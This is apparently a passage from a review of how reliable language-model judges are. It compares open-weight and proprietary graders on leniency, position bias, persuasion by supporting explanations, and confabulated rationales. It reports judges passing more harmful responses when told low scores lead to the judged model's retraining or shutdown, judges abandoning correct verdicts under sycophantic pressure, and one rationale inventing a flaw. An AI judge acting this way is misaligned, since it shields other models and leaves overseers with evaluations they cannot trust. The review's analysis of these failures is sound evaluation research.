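
Keeman and Keeman argue that the lenient open-weight models can recognise bad messages but are not disposed to criticise them. On their account, companies deliberately train their leading proprietary models to grade, while ordinary chat training teaches a model to be helpful and agreeable. An agreeable judge avoids the bottom of the scale. Because a failure is defined as a low score, even a small upward shift in scores can take a judge from catching many failures to catching almost none. For example, if the threshold is 2.5, a judge that gives 3 to every message that deserves a 2 will miss all of those failures.

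This mechanism is plausible but doesn't fit qwen3-14b very well. A judge that was merely generous would still score better messages above worse ones, yet the rank correlation between qwen3-14b's overall scores and the proprietary average was 0.01. Crowding near the top of the scale would weaken the correlation, but some should have remained if the differences between scores still reflected quality.

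Keeman and Keeman also point out that qwen3-8b and qwen3-14b behaved almost identically, so nearly doubling the size did not help. But both models are small and may lack the ability to make these distinctions. The study compares finished models, not training methods, so its account of why companies' models differ is a hypothesis.

### A judge trained to be stricter

If disposition is the problem, further training should help. Keeman and Keeman trained Gemma-4-26B to imitate a weighted average of the three proprietary judges. They chose the weights separately for each criterion, guided by the psychologist's ratings. For empathy, the weights were 60% for Claude, 25% for GPT-5.4-mini and 15% for Gemini. Training used about 2,800 examples and took under five hours on one graphics processor.

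Keeman and Keeman needed three attempts to train the model. The first version caught more failures but left out the crisis warning on nearly every message, apparently because the warning came last in the output, after the six scores. The second put the warning earlier but scored advice and boundaries too harshly. Its training data contained three copies of every failure, and 92% of failures involved one of those two criteria, so the model learned to fail messages on them indiscriminately. For the third, they repeated only the rarer kinds of failure.

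The table compares the third model with the original Gemma. ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures agreement between numerical ratings, and 1 is perfect.

| Agreement with the weighted average | Original Gemma-4-26B | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score (ICC) | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Empathy (ICC) | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Boundaries (ICC) | 0.78 | 0.735 |
| Advice (ICC) | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| User in crisis (kappa) | 0.65 | 0.82 |
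| Failures caught | 22% | 49% |

The trained judge is clearly closer to its target, but it still misses half of the failures. It did better with crises, detecting 92% of them. It identified the self-harm conversation as a crisis and wrote that the chatbot's reply was too soft. But it still passed the reply, scoring it 2.5 for crisis handling, where only scores below 2.5 count as failures.

These results probably make the judge look somewhat better than it is, because they cover all 3,000 messages and the training examples came from the same set, with only the psychologist's messages held out. The training target, a weighted average of three proprietary judges' scores, also limits what the judge can learn. The psychologist gave the self-harm reply 0 for empathy, but even the strictest proprietary judge gave it 4, so no weighted average of their scores could produce the right answer.

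The experiment doesn't settle the argument about disposition either, because Gemma was the one open-weight model that already gave low scores. A stronger test would train qwen3-14b or phi4 the same way and see whether they began to catch failures.

### Twenty-one judges on the same pairs

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared eight open-weight and 13 proprietary judges on three benchmarks. All three are pairwise, so they show how well the judges tell better answers from worse ones, but not whether a judge would approve everything.

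On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons labelled with human preferences, every judge's raw agreement with people was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than its kappa. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, agreed with people 84.5% of the time and had a kappa of 0.49. The proprietary Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed 85.1% of the time and had a kappa of 0.48. The gap averaged 39 points for the open-weight judges and 38 for the proprietary ones, so openness does not explain it.

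Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between raw agreement and kappa to chance agreement, but chance can explain only part of it. People could prefer either answer or call a tie, and if the three verdicts were equally common, chance agreement would be about one third. Raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. Much of the gap may therefore come from judges picking a winner where people called a tie, which is a real disagreement rather than an effect of chance.

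Norman and colleagues also had 17 of the judges repeat their verdicts, and showed every judge each pair of answers in both orders. A judge with no position bias would pick the first answer half the time. Qwen3-8B differed from this by 19 percentage points, choosing one position about 69% of the time. Yet its self-agreement across repeated runs was 0.992 out of 1, the highest of any judge. High self-agreement doesn't rule out position bias, because a judge that always picks the same position will repeat itself perfectly, whatever the answers contain. The proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash also combined the two, with a smaller position bias of 12.5 points and a self-agreement of 0.988.

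Neither the open-weight nor the proprietary judges consistently had less position bias. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, had a bias of 0.4 points, the same as the proprietary Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4, also proprietary, had a bias of 8.3 points.

### Small local judges against people

Tiwari found the same contrast between consistency and accuracy in judges that score one text at a time. LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, running locally, each scored 300 short answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen for 92.3%. But their scores correlated only weakly with the average score of nine human raters, at 0.28 for LLaMA and 0.34 for Qwen. The raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.97 on average, so disagreement among them can't explain the models' low correlations.

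Both judges scored too high, LLaMA by 23 points on average and Qwen by 9.5. Their scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.53) than with human scores, which suggests that they made some of the same mistakes. Anyone who used one model to check the other would therefore overestimate how accurate both were.

Accuracy depended a lot on the task. On factual questions, the judges' scores correlated with people's at 0.59 for LLaMA and 0.68 for Qwen. On mathematics, the correlations were 0.03 for LLaMA and 0.51 for Qwen, even though the two models are about the same size. A very small version of GPT-2 wrote all the answers, so the study shows how these judges treat mostly weak writing, not the fluent but flawed explanations that a modern model produces. The study included no proprietary judge.

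### Without a reference, scores bunch near the top

Leniency is easier to see when a judge has no reference answer. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) took 5,000 prompts, each with one answer that GPT-4 preferred and one that it rejected, and had twelve open-weight judges score every answer separately. The preferred answers usually averaged above 8 out of 10, but some judges gave the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8.

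A rejected answer only has to be worse than the preferred one, so it isn't necessarily bad. Ties, where a model gives both answers the same score, are stronger evidence that these scores carry little information. On a five-point scale, InternLM2.5-20B scored the preferred answer higher in 16.9% of pairs and tied 69%. Even Llama 70B, the best of the twelve at scoring the preferred answer higher, tied 42.5% of pairs. On a ten-point scale, it tied 27.1%.

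Counting each tie as half a correct choice, as AUROC does, gives a fairer measure of these judges. On the ten-point scale, Llama 70B scores 75%. Prometheus-v2 7B, an open-weight model trained specifically to judge text, scores 50%, the same as guessing. (These figures measure agreement with GPT-4, which can itself be wrong.)

Girrbach and colleagues also found that some judges have more information about quality than their scores show. A model assigns a probability to every score it could give, and averaging the possible scores, weighted by probability, gives a finer rating, such as 7.6 instead of 8. This raised average accuracy by up to five percentage points. The method worked poorly for Qwen3-14B, but a simple classifier trained on that model's internal activity recovered useful information about quality.

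This gives some support to the argument about disposition, because Qwen3-14B, one of the models that praised nearly everything in the mental-health study, seems to represent differences in quality that its scores don't reflect. But the classifier learned from labelled examples which parts of the model's activity to use, so the result doesn't show that the model could use this information on its own. The answers were also general, and a model might represent their quality without recognising an unsafe reply to someone in distress.

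Girrbach and colleagues tested no proprietary judges, so their study can't show whether bunching is worse in open-weight models. Judges also don't always err upwards. In *LLM Judges as Raters (2026)*, 12 judges scored 977 Brazilian school-leaving essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, they scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Any imperfect judge would show some of this pattern, because the human markers misjudged some of the essays to which they gave extreme marks. But a general tendency to praise can't explain a shortfall of 216 points. These judges avoided both ends of the scale, which makes poor texts look better and excellent ones look worse.

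The judges also differed widely in strictness. On another set of essays, judges differed by 15% to 33% of the scoring range, while two trained human raters differed by at most 1%. An average of 80 from one judge may therefore mean something quite different from an 80 from another.

### When open-weight judges do well

In one study, the best judge had open weights and the newest proprietary models were among the worst. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) had models translate requirements such as "the drone can guarantee that it will return to base" into logical formulas. Six judges decided whether each translation meant the same as a reference formula. Two experts checked 599 of the translations and reached a shared verdict on all but one.

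| Judge | Agreement with experts | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B (open-weight) | 81.8% | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open-weight) | 73.7% | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 (proprietary) | 72.7% | 0.44 |
| Gemma-2-27B (open-weight) | 59.4% | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 (proprietary) | 56.9% | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.2 (proprietary) | 50.7% | 0.16 |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 did badly because they were too strict. They often rejected translations that differed from the reference only in a name, such as "patient_discharged" instead of "discharged", although the rubric required them to accept such changes. When both rejected a translation that Llama accepted, the experts agreed with Llama in 160 cases and with the GPT models in 26. GPT-5.4 was just as strict with its own translations, so favouritism can't have been the cause.

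Aruta and colleagues conclude that the models best at translating are the worst at judging, but six judges on one unusual task are too few to establish that as a rule. Llama never rejected a translation that both GPT models accepted, so it was simply more lenient than they were, on a task where leniency was usually right. Its kappa of 0.59 shows that it could distinguish good translations from bad ones to some extent. But the experts' sample deliberately included many items on which the judges disagreed, which probably made the strict judges look worse than they would on ordinary items. For a grader of loan explanations, leniency is the problem instead, because a false approval can lead to someone being denied a second time.

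*Faithful Activation Verbalization* provides more modest evidence in favour of open-weight judges. In its experiment, several models scored 2,000 short answers to questions about a text. The rank correlation between Qwen3-32B and the proprietary GPT-4.1-mini was 0.88, and Qwen3-32B agreed equally well with Llama-3.3-70B. The judges could see the source text, and the rubric required a score of 0 for a wrong name, date or place, so they were mostly checking facts against the text. Rank correlation also doesn't measure whether one judge is more lenient than another, and there were no human ratings to test whether any of the judges was right.

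### Size, age and openness

Many comparisons of open-weight and proprietary judges are really comparisons of small, old models with large, new ones. In the mental-health study, the six open-weight models that failed have 8 to 14 billion parameters and came out in 2024 or 2025. The seventh, Gemma-4-26B, succeeded. It is the largest and the only one from 2026, but it uses only about 4 billion of its parameters for each word, fewer than any of the others. Its success therefore can't be due simply to more computation per word, and newer training is a likelier reason.

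The table groups the results of Norman and colleagues' 21-judge comparison by each judge's release year, to hold age roughly constant. The comparison's hardest benchmark, JudgeBench, has 350 pairs of answers in which one answer is objectively correct, which makes it more relevant to checking explanations than a benchmark of human preferences.

| Year of release | Average kappa, open-weight judges | Average kappa, proprietary judges |
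|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.28 (2 judges) | 0.32 (2 judges) |
| 2025 | 0.51 (3 judges) | 0.57 (6 judges) |
| 2026 | 0.68 (3 judges) | 0.70 (5 judges) |

A judge's age matters much more here than whether its weights are open. The three best judges were all proprietary, with Claude Opus 4.6 first at 0.88. The open-weight Kimi K2.5 came fourth at 0.72, well ahead of the proprietary GPT-5.4 at 0.61, with reasoning switched off for both. Two other open-weight models, MiniMax M2.7 and GPT-oss 120B, also beat GPT-5.4, but that comparison may be unfair because their listed settings don't switch reasoning off.

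Each group contains only a few models, and their sizes vary widely. The 2026 proprietary average, for instance, includes GPT-5.4-mini, which scored only 0.37. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of these models, but the mini version is presumably much smaller than GPT-5.4, so a new proprietary judge can also be weak if it is small.

Comparing models from the same family shows the effect of size more directly. These figures come from the ten-point ratings of Girrbach and colleagues, with ties again counted as half.

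| Family (all open-weight) | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 54% (8B) | 75% (70B) |
| Selene, trained to judge | 53% (8B) | 73% (70B) |
| Qwen3 | 65% (14B) | 64% (32B) |

The 70-billion-parameter Llama did much better than the 8-billion-parameter one, although it is also a later release. Increasing the size from 14 to 32 billion parameters did not help.

Large models are not reliable on every task either. Llama-3.3-70B was the best judge of logical formulas and came fifth of 21 on MT-Bench, but it came 20th on JudgeBench, where it had no reference and had to work out which answer was correct. Even judges of similar size, age and openness can differ widely, as Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B did on explanations of denied requests.

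## Experiments that add persuasive text or social pressure

The comparisons so far show how often judges approve flawed texts, but seldom why, because good and bad texts differ in many ways at once and a judge could be responding to any of them. A more direct test keeps the judged answer fixed and changes only the text around it. Any change in the verdict beyond random variation must then come from the surrounding text.

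### The same answer, with and without an explanation

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 14 judges images, each with a question about it and a proposed answer. The images included medical scans and charts. GPT-5.4 mini wrote all 180 answers, of which 84 were right and 96 wrong. Each judge rated the answers as definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct, and the researchers counted the first two ratings as rejections.

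The judges saw each answer alone and with several kinds of added text. A plain justification explained why the answer was right. A reasoning trace contained the steps GPT-5.4 mini wrote when it first answered. Persuasive arguments were those steps rewritten to convince the reader. The two controls were generic filler and a reasoning trace from a different question in the same field.

Cai and colleagues report two rates. The correct rejection rate (CRR) is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, and the incorrect rejection rate (IRR) is the share of right answers that it rejects:

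CRR = P(reject | answer is wrong)

IRR = P(reject | answer is right)

The false approval rate is therefore 100% minus the CRR. These are the averages for the 14 judges:

| Text shown with the answer | CRR | IRR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Generic filler | 45.5% | 25.1% |
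| Reasoning about a different question | 74.5% | 54.0% |

Adding any text that supported the answer cut rejections of wrong answers by 12.5 to 13.8 points and rejections of right answers by 10.7 to 11.6 points. Deliberate persuasion worked no better than a plain justification, so a judge can go wrong even when no one is trying to mislead it. The researchers tried 41 styles of persuasion and found no correlation between the amount of rhetoric in a style and its effect.

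The controls show that the judges' verdicts depended on what the text said. Filler made the judges slightly stricter, and reasoning about the wrong question made them much stricter. A judge that praised everything would not have become stricter when the explanation didn't match the answer.

Explanations changed even verdicts that had seemed firm. Judges passed 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" when they saw them alone, once a supporting explanation was added. Some verdicts would have changed without an explanation, but only 10% changed when filler was added instead.

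### A lower bar or a weaker ability

These results have two possible explanations. Suppose a judge internally scores how correct each answer looks and approves answers that score above a threshold. The scores of right answers form a bell curve, and the scores of wrong answers form an overlapping one centered on a lower score. The judge will approve more wrong answers if the threshold drops, or if the scores of wrong answers move closer to those of right answers, which means the judge has become worse at telling them apart.

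Signal detection theory, a method long used in psychology, measures these two things separately. The distance between the curves is d′ ("d-prime"), and the position of the bar relative to the midpoint between them is c. Both are in standard deviations:

d′ = z(CRR) − z(IRR)

c = ½ [z(CRR) + z(IRR)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(31%) is about −0.5, z(16%) is about −1 and z(7%) is about −1.5. A judge with a higher d′ is better at telling right from wrong, and a judge with a lower c approves more readily.

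Take an invented judge that rejects half of wrong answers and 16% of right ones. After we add explanations, it rejects only 31% of wrong answers. What happened depends on how it now treats the right answers:

| | CRR | IRR | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| After, if only the bar dropped | 31% | 7% | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| After, if only the ability weakened | 31% | 31% | 0 | −0.5 |

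If only the bar dropped, a stricter pass mark could undo the damage. If only the ability weakened, the judge is now guessing.

In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, supporting text lowered the judges' threshold for acceptance (c) by 0.39 to 0.45 on average. Their ability to discriminate (d′) rose by 0.04 to 0.09, which was not statistically significant. That ability may still have changed, because the 95% confidence interval for the change in d′ with plain justifications runs from −0.16 to +0.26. The published rates imply an average d′ of only about 0.6 without supporting text, so the data are compatible with a loss of about a quarter of the judges' ability or a gain of more than a third.

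A change like this is hard to see in overall accuracy, because approving more right answers offsets approving more wrong ones. The judges' accuracy fell only from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. Accuracy rose for the open-weight Gemma 3-27B, even though its rate of rejecting wrong answers fell by 8 to 10 points.

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025), a study of debates between models, has the same problem. It tested two open-weight judges, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, with instructions to be sycophantic to eight different degrees, and found that this hardly changed the accuracy of the debates' outcomes. The paper concludes that a judge's level of sycophancy matters little, but the judges could have become much more lenient or strict without much effect on accuracy.

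### Which judges explanations swayed

The effect was much larger in open-weight judges. With a plain justification, the average CRR of the eight open-weight judges fell from 46% to 25%, while that of the six proprietary judges fell from 37% to 36%. The proprietary average changed little partly because CRR rose for two of the judges, while it fell by 4 to 9 points for the other four.

One of the two exceptions was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rejected 61.5% of wrong answers when they were shown alone and 67.7% when they came with a plain justification. The explanations didn't help it spot errors, since generic filler raised its CRR even more, to 69.8%. It seems to become slightly stricter when any text is added, with little regard to the content. The other exception was GPT-5.6 Luna, whose CRR rose from 28.1% to 38.5% and which did become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But on a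 second set of questions, about objects in everyday scenes, its CRR fell from 75.0% to 70.8%.

Openness may not explain the difference between the open-weight and proprietary judges. The open-weight judges have 2 to 32 billion parameters, and they were worse at the task even without explanations. Their published rates imply an average d′ of about 0.4 in that condition, compared with 0.9 for the proprietary judges. A judge that can't work out the answer from the image has little to go on but the explanation.

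Knowing the answer partly protects a judge from persuasive arguments. Cai and colleagues also used 70 easier questions, which the judges could answer themselves 93% of the time, and paired them with deliberately wrong answers. Persuasive arguments lowered the average CRR from 84% to 77%, about half the drop on the harder questions.

The experiment may understate the effect on ordinary grading because it usually presented the answer and the explanation separately, whereas most judges receive them as a single text. When the researchers merged the two for six open-weight judges, supporting text raised the average rating of wrong answers by 20 to 23 points out of 100, compared with about 14 when the two were separate. A letter explaining a loan denial is also a single text, so a judge has to check its conclusion while reading the argument for it.

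### Well-rated explanations of energy forecasts

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help a judge at all, using forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. A machine-learning model made the forecasts, and SHAP measured the influence of each input, such as the previous week's use. GPT-4o and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 then turned these numbers into short explanations for lay readers. In an earlier study by the same group, explanations that these two models wrote this way averaged 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5 for quality.

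GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 also played the readers. They made 2,730 judgments in five experiments, with these results:

| Task | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the forecast's error is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, run again with a control | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how changed inputs would alter the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five past weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
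| Recognise normal inputs as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise abnormal inputs as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the gains is statistically significant. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that an explanation can score well and still be useless, which is plausible, but their first four experiments are weak evidence for it. In these comparisons the prompts included the SHAP values, so the explanations mostly repeated information the judges already had. The judges were also bad at estimating errors. The error was "medium" in 29 of the 60 weeks, so always answering "medium" would have scored 48%, slightly better than the judges' best result.

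The first two rows also show how noisy the results are. Both report the same comparison, with and without the same explanations, on the same data and weeks, yet accuracy with explanations was 39.2% in one run and 47.9% in the other. This difference between runs is larger than the effect of adding the explanations.

### Did the explanations make judges more confident?

The judges also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In the first experiment, confidence averaged 3.33 when judges saw only the forecast and its inputs, 3.81 when they also saw the SHAP values and the forecasting model's accuracy, and 3.92 when they saw the explanation as well. Most of the rise came from adding the SHAP values and accuracy, and the further increase from adding the explanation was not significant (p = .62). The detailed results therefore support a narrower claim than the study's abstract, according to which explanations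 inflate confidence and the mere presence of text causes the increase.

In the second experiment, the explanation raised confidence from 3.81 to 3.95, a significant increase (p = .002). The control, an explanation written for a different week, raised it to 3.90, just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = .051). This control still contained specific claims about the same household and forecasting model, although Lukassen and colleagues describe it as free of content. A test of whether mere text raises confidence would need a control closer to the generic filler that Cai and colleagues used.

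Explanations had no significant effect on confidence in the next two experiments (p = .49 and p = .97). The evidence for inflated confidence therefore comes mainly from one rise of 0.14 on a five-point scale.

### Abnormal inputs

The last experiment produced a clearer result. Lukassen and colleagues altered the household's past electricity use so that it looked far too low for winter or far too high for summer, which made the forecasts worthless. Judges flagged 30% of these forecasts as unreliable when they saw no explanation, but only 15% when they saw one. The explanations described the forecasting model's behaviour accurately but apparently made the strange inputs seem normal.

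The study describes this as a reduced ability to flag unreliable forecasts. Signal detection theory suggests a different reading, because the judges also raised fewer false alarms, wrongly flagging 5.0% of normal forecasts without an explanation and 1.7% with one. The calculated d′ is about 1.1 in both cases, while c falls from about −1.1 to −1.6. The judges apparently still distinguished normal from abnormal forecasts equally well, but required stronger evidence before flagging one. The calculation is rough because it rests on only ten false alarms in total, but the result matches the pattern in the image experiment.

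This matters to anyone using a judge to catch rare failures. If nearly all forecasts are normal, lowering the bar for accepting a forecast slightly improves overall accuracy, even though the judge now misses half of the failures it used to catch.

### Challenging a verdict

An explanation at least offers reasons.

*Jagged Judges* tests whether judges defer to pressure, which is often little more than disagreement. Each judge gave a verdict, which was then challenged either once or over ten turns. Some challenges were scripted, such as an expression of doubt or a claim that others disagreed, and others came from a second model that adapted its arguments to the judge's replies. All nine judges were proprietary, and most tasks were to decide whether a text was harmful or toxic.

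A verdict counted as changed if it switched between yes and no or, on a five-point scale, usually if it moved by at least two points. Repeating the question with trivial changes altered 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the judge. A single scripted challenge altered 32% of GPT-5's verdicts and 26% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, but 7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. About half of all verdicts had changed by the tenth turn against the adaptive model.

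A judge that gives consistent verdicts can still change them under pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent of the nine models when the researchers repeated the question, but it was the fourth easiest to sway under sustained pressure, changing 44% of its verdicts.

Most changes moved the verdict away from the correct label, 56% to 63% of them with scripted challenges and 70% with the adaptive model. *Jagged Judges* interprets this as sycophancy overpowering accurate reassessment. But the challenges always opposed the first verdict, whether it was right or wrong. If a judge were right 60% of the time and changed its yes-or-no verdicts at random, 60% of the changes would be for the worse. The scripted results are therefore about what we'd expect if judges gave way regardless of whether they were right. The results are still a good reason not to let people argue with a judge until it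 agrees.

Surprisingly, yes-or-no verdicts tended to become stricter under pressure, while scores on a five-point scale tended to become more lenient. *Jagged Judges* suggests that a score can drift towards leniency in small steps, whereas a yes-or-no verdict has to switch all at once. The starting verdicts may also matter, because a judge that first calls most texts safe can change most of its verdicts only to "unsafe".

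These rates are probably higher than a typical user would see, because the researchers chose borderline texts. On an unselected sample from one dataset, scripted challenges changed verdicts less often, by 5 to 13 percentage points, but the adaptive model changed them about as often as before. The study also counts only changed verdicts, so it would miss a judge that kept its score but softened its rationale. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), which studies models that analyse data, measures changes in facts and tone separately for a similar reason.

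### Consequences for the model being judged

Context can also sway a judge when nobody disagrees with it. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight judges (Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) label 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. The judges labelled each response under four conditions. One was neutral, and the other three each added a statement about the consequences of the scores, which had no bearing on whether a response was safe: low-scoring models would be retrained, low-scoring models would be permanently shut down, or high-scoring models would be widely released.

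The largest effect was on subtly harmful responses to requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. DeepSeek-R1 labelled 33.1% of them unsafe in the neutral condition and 23.3% when high scores would lead to release. Gupta and colleagues had expected the prospect of release to make judges stricter, since a mistake could then reach millions of people.

Most effects were much smaller. The study reports average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 points towards leniency on its two safety benchmarks, but the averages in its detailed results are only 0.3 to 2.6 points. It also counts 58 of 72 comparisons as lenient, including those in which nothing changed, whereas the detailed results show that 46 became more lenient, 16 became stricter and 10 stayed the same. On the second benchmark, WildGuard, Qwen hardly changed, and DeepSeek-R1 became slightly stricter when high scores would lead to release. The tendency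 towards leniency is therefore weak and depends on the texts.

Where the effect did appear, the judges again seem to have lowered their bar for accepting a response. On HarmBench, the prospect of retraining made all three judges flag fewer subtly harmful responses and also fewer good ones. Qwen's flag rate fell from 38.7% to 32.7% for harmful responses and from 10.0% to 7.3% for good ones, which leaves d′ at 1.0. For the other two judges, d′ changed by less than 0.1. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found a similar pattern outside judging, in 13 models that had to decide how to respond to requests. The type of system prompt affected their bar much more than their ability to discriminate.

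Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for any mention of the consequences and found none in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that the influence doesn't show in a judge's reasoning. However, their search terms included ordinary words such as "production" and "consequence", which we'd expect to appear by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful requests. The lack of any matches is therefore suspicious, and a fault in the search could also explain it.

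### One tendency or two

Deference and unconditional praise can look alike. Supporting explanations and irrelevant consequences both tended to lower judges' threshold for approval, and a judge with a low enough threshold approves everything. Training could also cause both deference and unconditional praise. But if they were a single tendency, we would expect the most lenient judges to be the easiest to sway, and we would expect pressure to make judges more lenient.

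Judges that are strict by default can still be easily swayed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest of the three proprietary judges in Keeman and Keeman's mental-health study, yet in *Jagged Judges* it kept only 51% of its verdicts under pressure, and only GPT-5 kept fewer. The two studies used different tasks, so this comparison is suggestive at best, but the image experiment shows a similar pattern. Without explanations, GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest bar of the 14 judges, and a plain justification lowered it by only 0.19. The open-weight Qwen3-VL-2B had the highest bar, which fell by 1.01. Across all 14 judges, the stricter ones generally moved further (a rank correlation of about 0.6, calculated from the published rates). Part of this correlation is arithmetic, since a lenient judge has less room to become more lenient.

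In *Jagged Judges*, pressure also made yes-or-no verdicts stricter, which a general bias toward approval can't easily explain. The evidence suggests that deference and unconditional praise are separate tendencies. It is weaker for open-weight judges, because none of these experiments challenged their verdicts directly.

A direct test would give the same open-weight judges sound and flawed explanations, sometimes with a note that an expert approves and sometimes with a note that an expert objects. A judge that is merely biased toward approval should respond mainly to the approving note, while one that defers to experts should respond to both. The difference matters because a stricter pass mark can correct for general leniency, but it can't stop the expert's opinion from changing the score.

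## Audits of the reasons judges give

Explanations, challenges and irrelevant remarks can all change a judge's verdict. A user can't tell from the score alone when this has happened, so they might read the judge's rationale. But a rationale can be wrong about the judged text or about how the judge reached its verdict, and these two errors need separate tests.

### False claims about the judged text

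*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review of 134 studies, calls such claims "evaluation hallucination" but gives no figure for how often they occur. It offers two examples. In a 2024 study of clinical trial design, Curran and colleagues gave a judge built on GPT-4o a matching task to evaluate, and the judge "solved" it by changing the problem. In a 2025 study, Vasilev and colleagues found judges unreliable at noticing false statements in medical summaries. The second example shows judges being too lenient rather than making things up, so the review's only example of invention comes from a single prototype.

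A more direct approach is to read a sample of rationales, as Biskupski and Kleber did in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026). Their judges mostly decided whether chatbot replies were harmful, illegal or otherwise unsuitable, and gave reasons in at most 50 words. Up to 98% of the rationales from the proprietary GPT-4o and the open-weight QwQ-32B were high quality. For the smaller open-weight Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was 80% to 86%, depending on the prompt.

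These figures don't measure confabulation, because a rationale can be poor without containing a false claim. Biskupski and Kleber attribute the few weak rationales from GPT-4o and QwQ to reading the task differently from the human annotator. Qwen's were often too general or didn't fit the verdict. They don't count invented claims separately. They also don't say how many rationales they audited, so the precision of the percentages is unknown. Good rationales tended to accompany correct verdicts, so the percentages may partly reflect how often each judge was right.

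One of Qwen's rationales contains an invented flaw. Someone had asked a chatbot how to identify and steal valuable artwork. The chatbot replied that this was illegal and risky, and advised against it. Qwen's rationale was that the reply "does not completely avoid providing information on how to identify such items", but the reply contains no such information. Biskupski and Kleber use this case to illustrate vagueness and a poor fit with the verdict, but it is also a confabulation. Qwen's verdict ("not illegal") was correct, so an audit of verdicts alone would have missed the problem.

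Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, tested judges on pairs of short explanations that GPT-4o wrote for questions in fields such as medicine, law and physics. One explanation in each pair contained a planted error: an invented fact, reversed logic, an overstated claim or a missing qualification. Each judge picked the better explanation and gave a reason. When a judge picked correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked whether the reason identified the relevant error or point of comparison.

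On 245 hard items, each of which at least one judge had got wrong, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a relevant reason for 83.3% of its correct verdicts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 44.4%. A judge that can't find the error still has an even chance of picking the right explanation, and it then has to write some reason for its choice.

Flash didn't necessarily confabulate in the other 55.6% of cases. Some of those rationales were just vague, and a remark such as "this answer is more precise" invents nothing specific. The test can also miss confabulation, since a rationale that names the planted error and then makes up a second one would pass. None of the three studies counted invented claims in rationales about explanations, so they don't show how common such claims are.

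### Checking a rationale claim by claim

Researchers already have a method for counting false claims in ordinary model output. In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, a judge splits a response into individual claims and decides whether the context and general knowledge support each one. The score is

faithfulness = number of supported claims / total number of claims.

*The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025), which evaluates financial language models, uses a finer version. Its judge labels each claim as supported, contradicted, unsupported or ambiguous, and provides up to two short quotations as evidence. Both works check answers, but the same method can check a rationale if the explanation serves as the source document:

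1. Split the rationale into claims that are each true or false on their own.
2. Separate claims about what the explanation contains from claims about whether it is correct and claims about how the judge decided.
3. For each claim about content, copy the exact passage that supports it. If the claim is that something is missing, read the whole explanation to confirm this.
4. Check claims about correctness against the policy, the facts or a reference answer.
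5. Set aside claims about the judge's own decision, which need an experiment.
6. Have a person review every claim that fails, along with a random sample of those that pass.

Here is the result for the rationale in the loan example:

| Claim in the rationale | Evidence needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation is accurate | Policy and facts | Contradicted |
| It is thorough | Policy and facts | Contradicted |
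| It cites the 14-month credit history | Explanation | Supported |
| It gives a phone number for appeals | Explanation | Contradicted |
| It does not mention the debt limit | Explanation | Supported |
| The applicant could be denied again | Policy and facts | Supported |
| The scores rest only on the policy and the facts | Experiment | Unknown |

The phone number is clearly an invention. "Accurate" and "thorough" are also false, but they restate the judge's mistake in giving two scores of 5. If we counted them as inventions, nearly every overgenerous verdict would also be a confabulation, and we couldn't study the two failures separately. Claims about content should therefore be reported on their own. In this rationale, two of the three content claims (67%) are supported.

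That percentage depends on how the checker splits the text. We could split the claim about credit history into two, one that the explanation mentions the history and another that it gives the length as 14 months. The share of supported claims would then be 75%, although the rationale hasn't changed. A long rationale full of trivial true claims would also score well even if it contained a serious invention. Reporting the share of rationales with at least one invented claim avoids this problem, though longer rationales have more chances to contain one.

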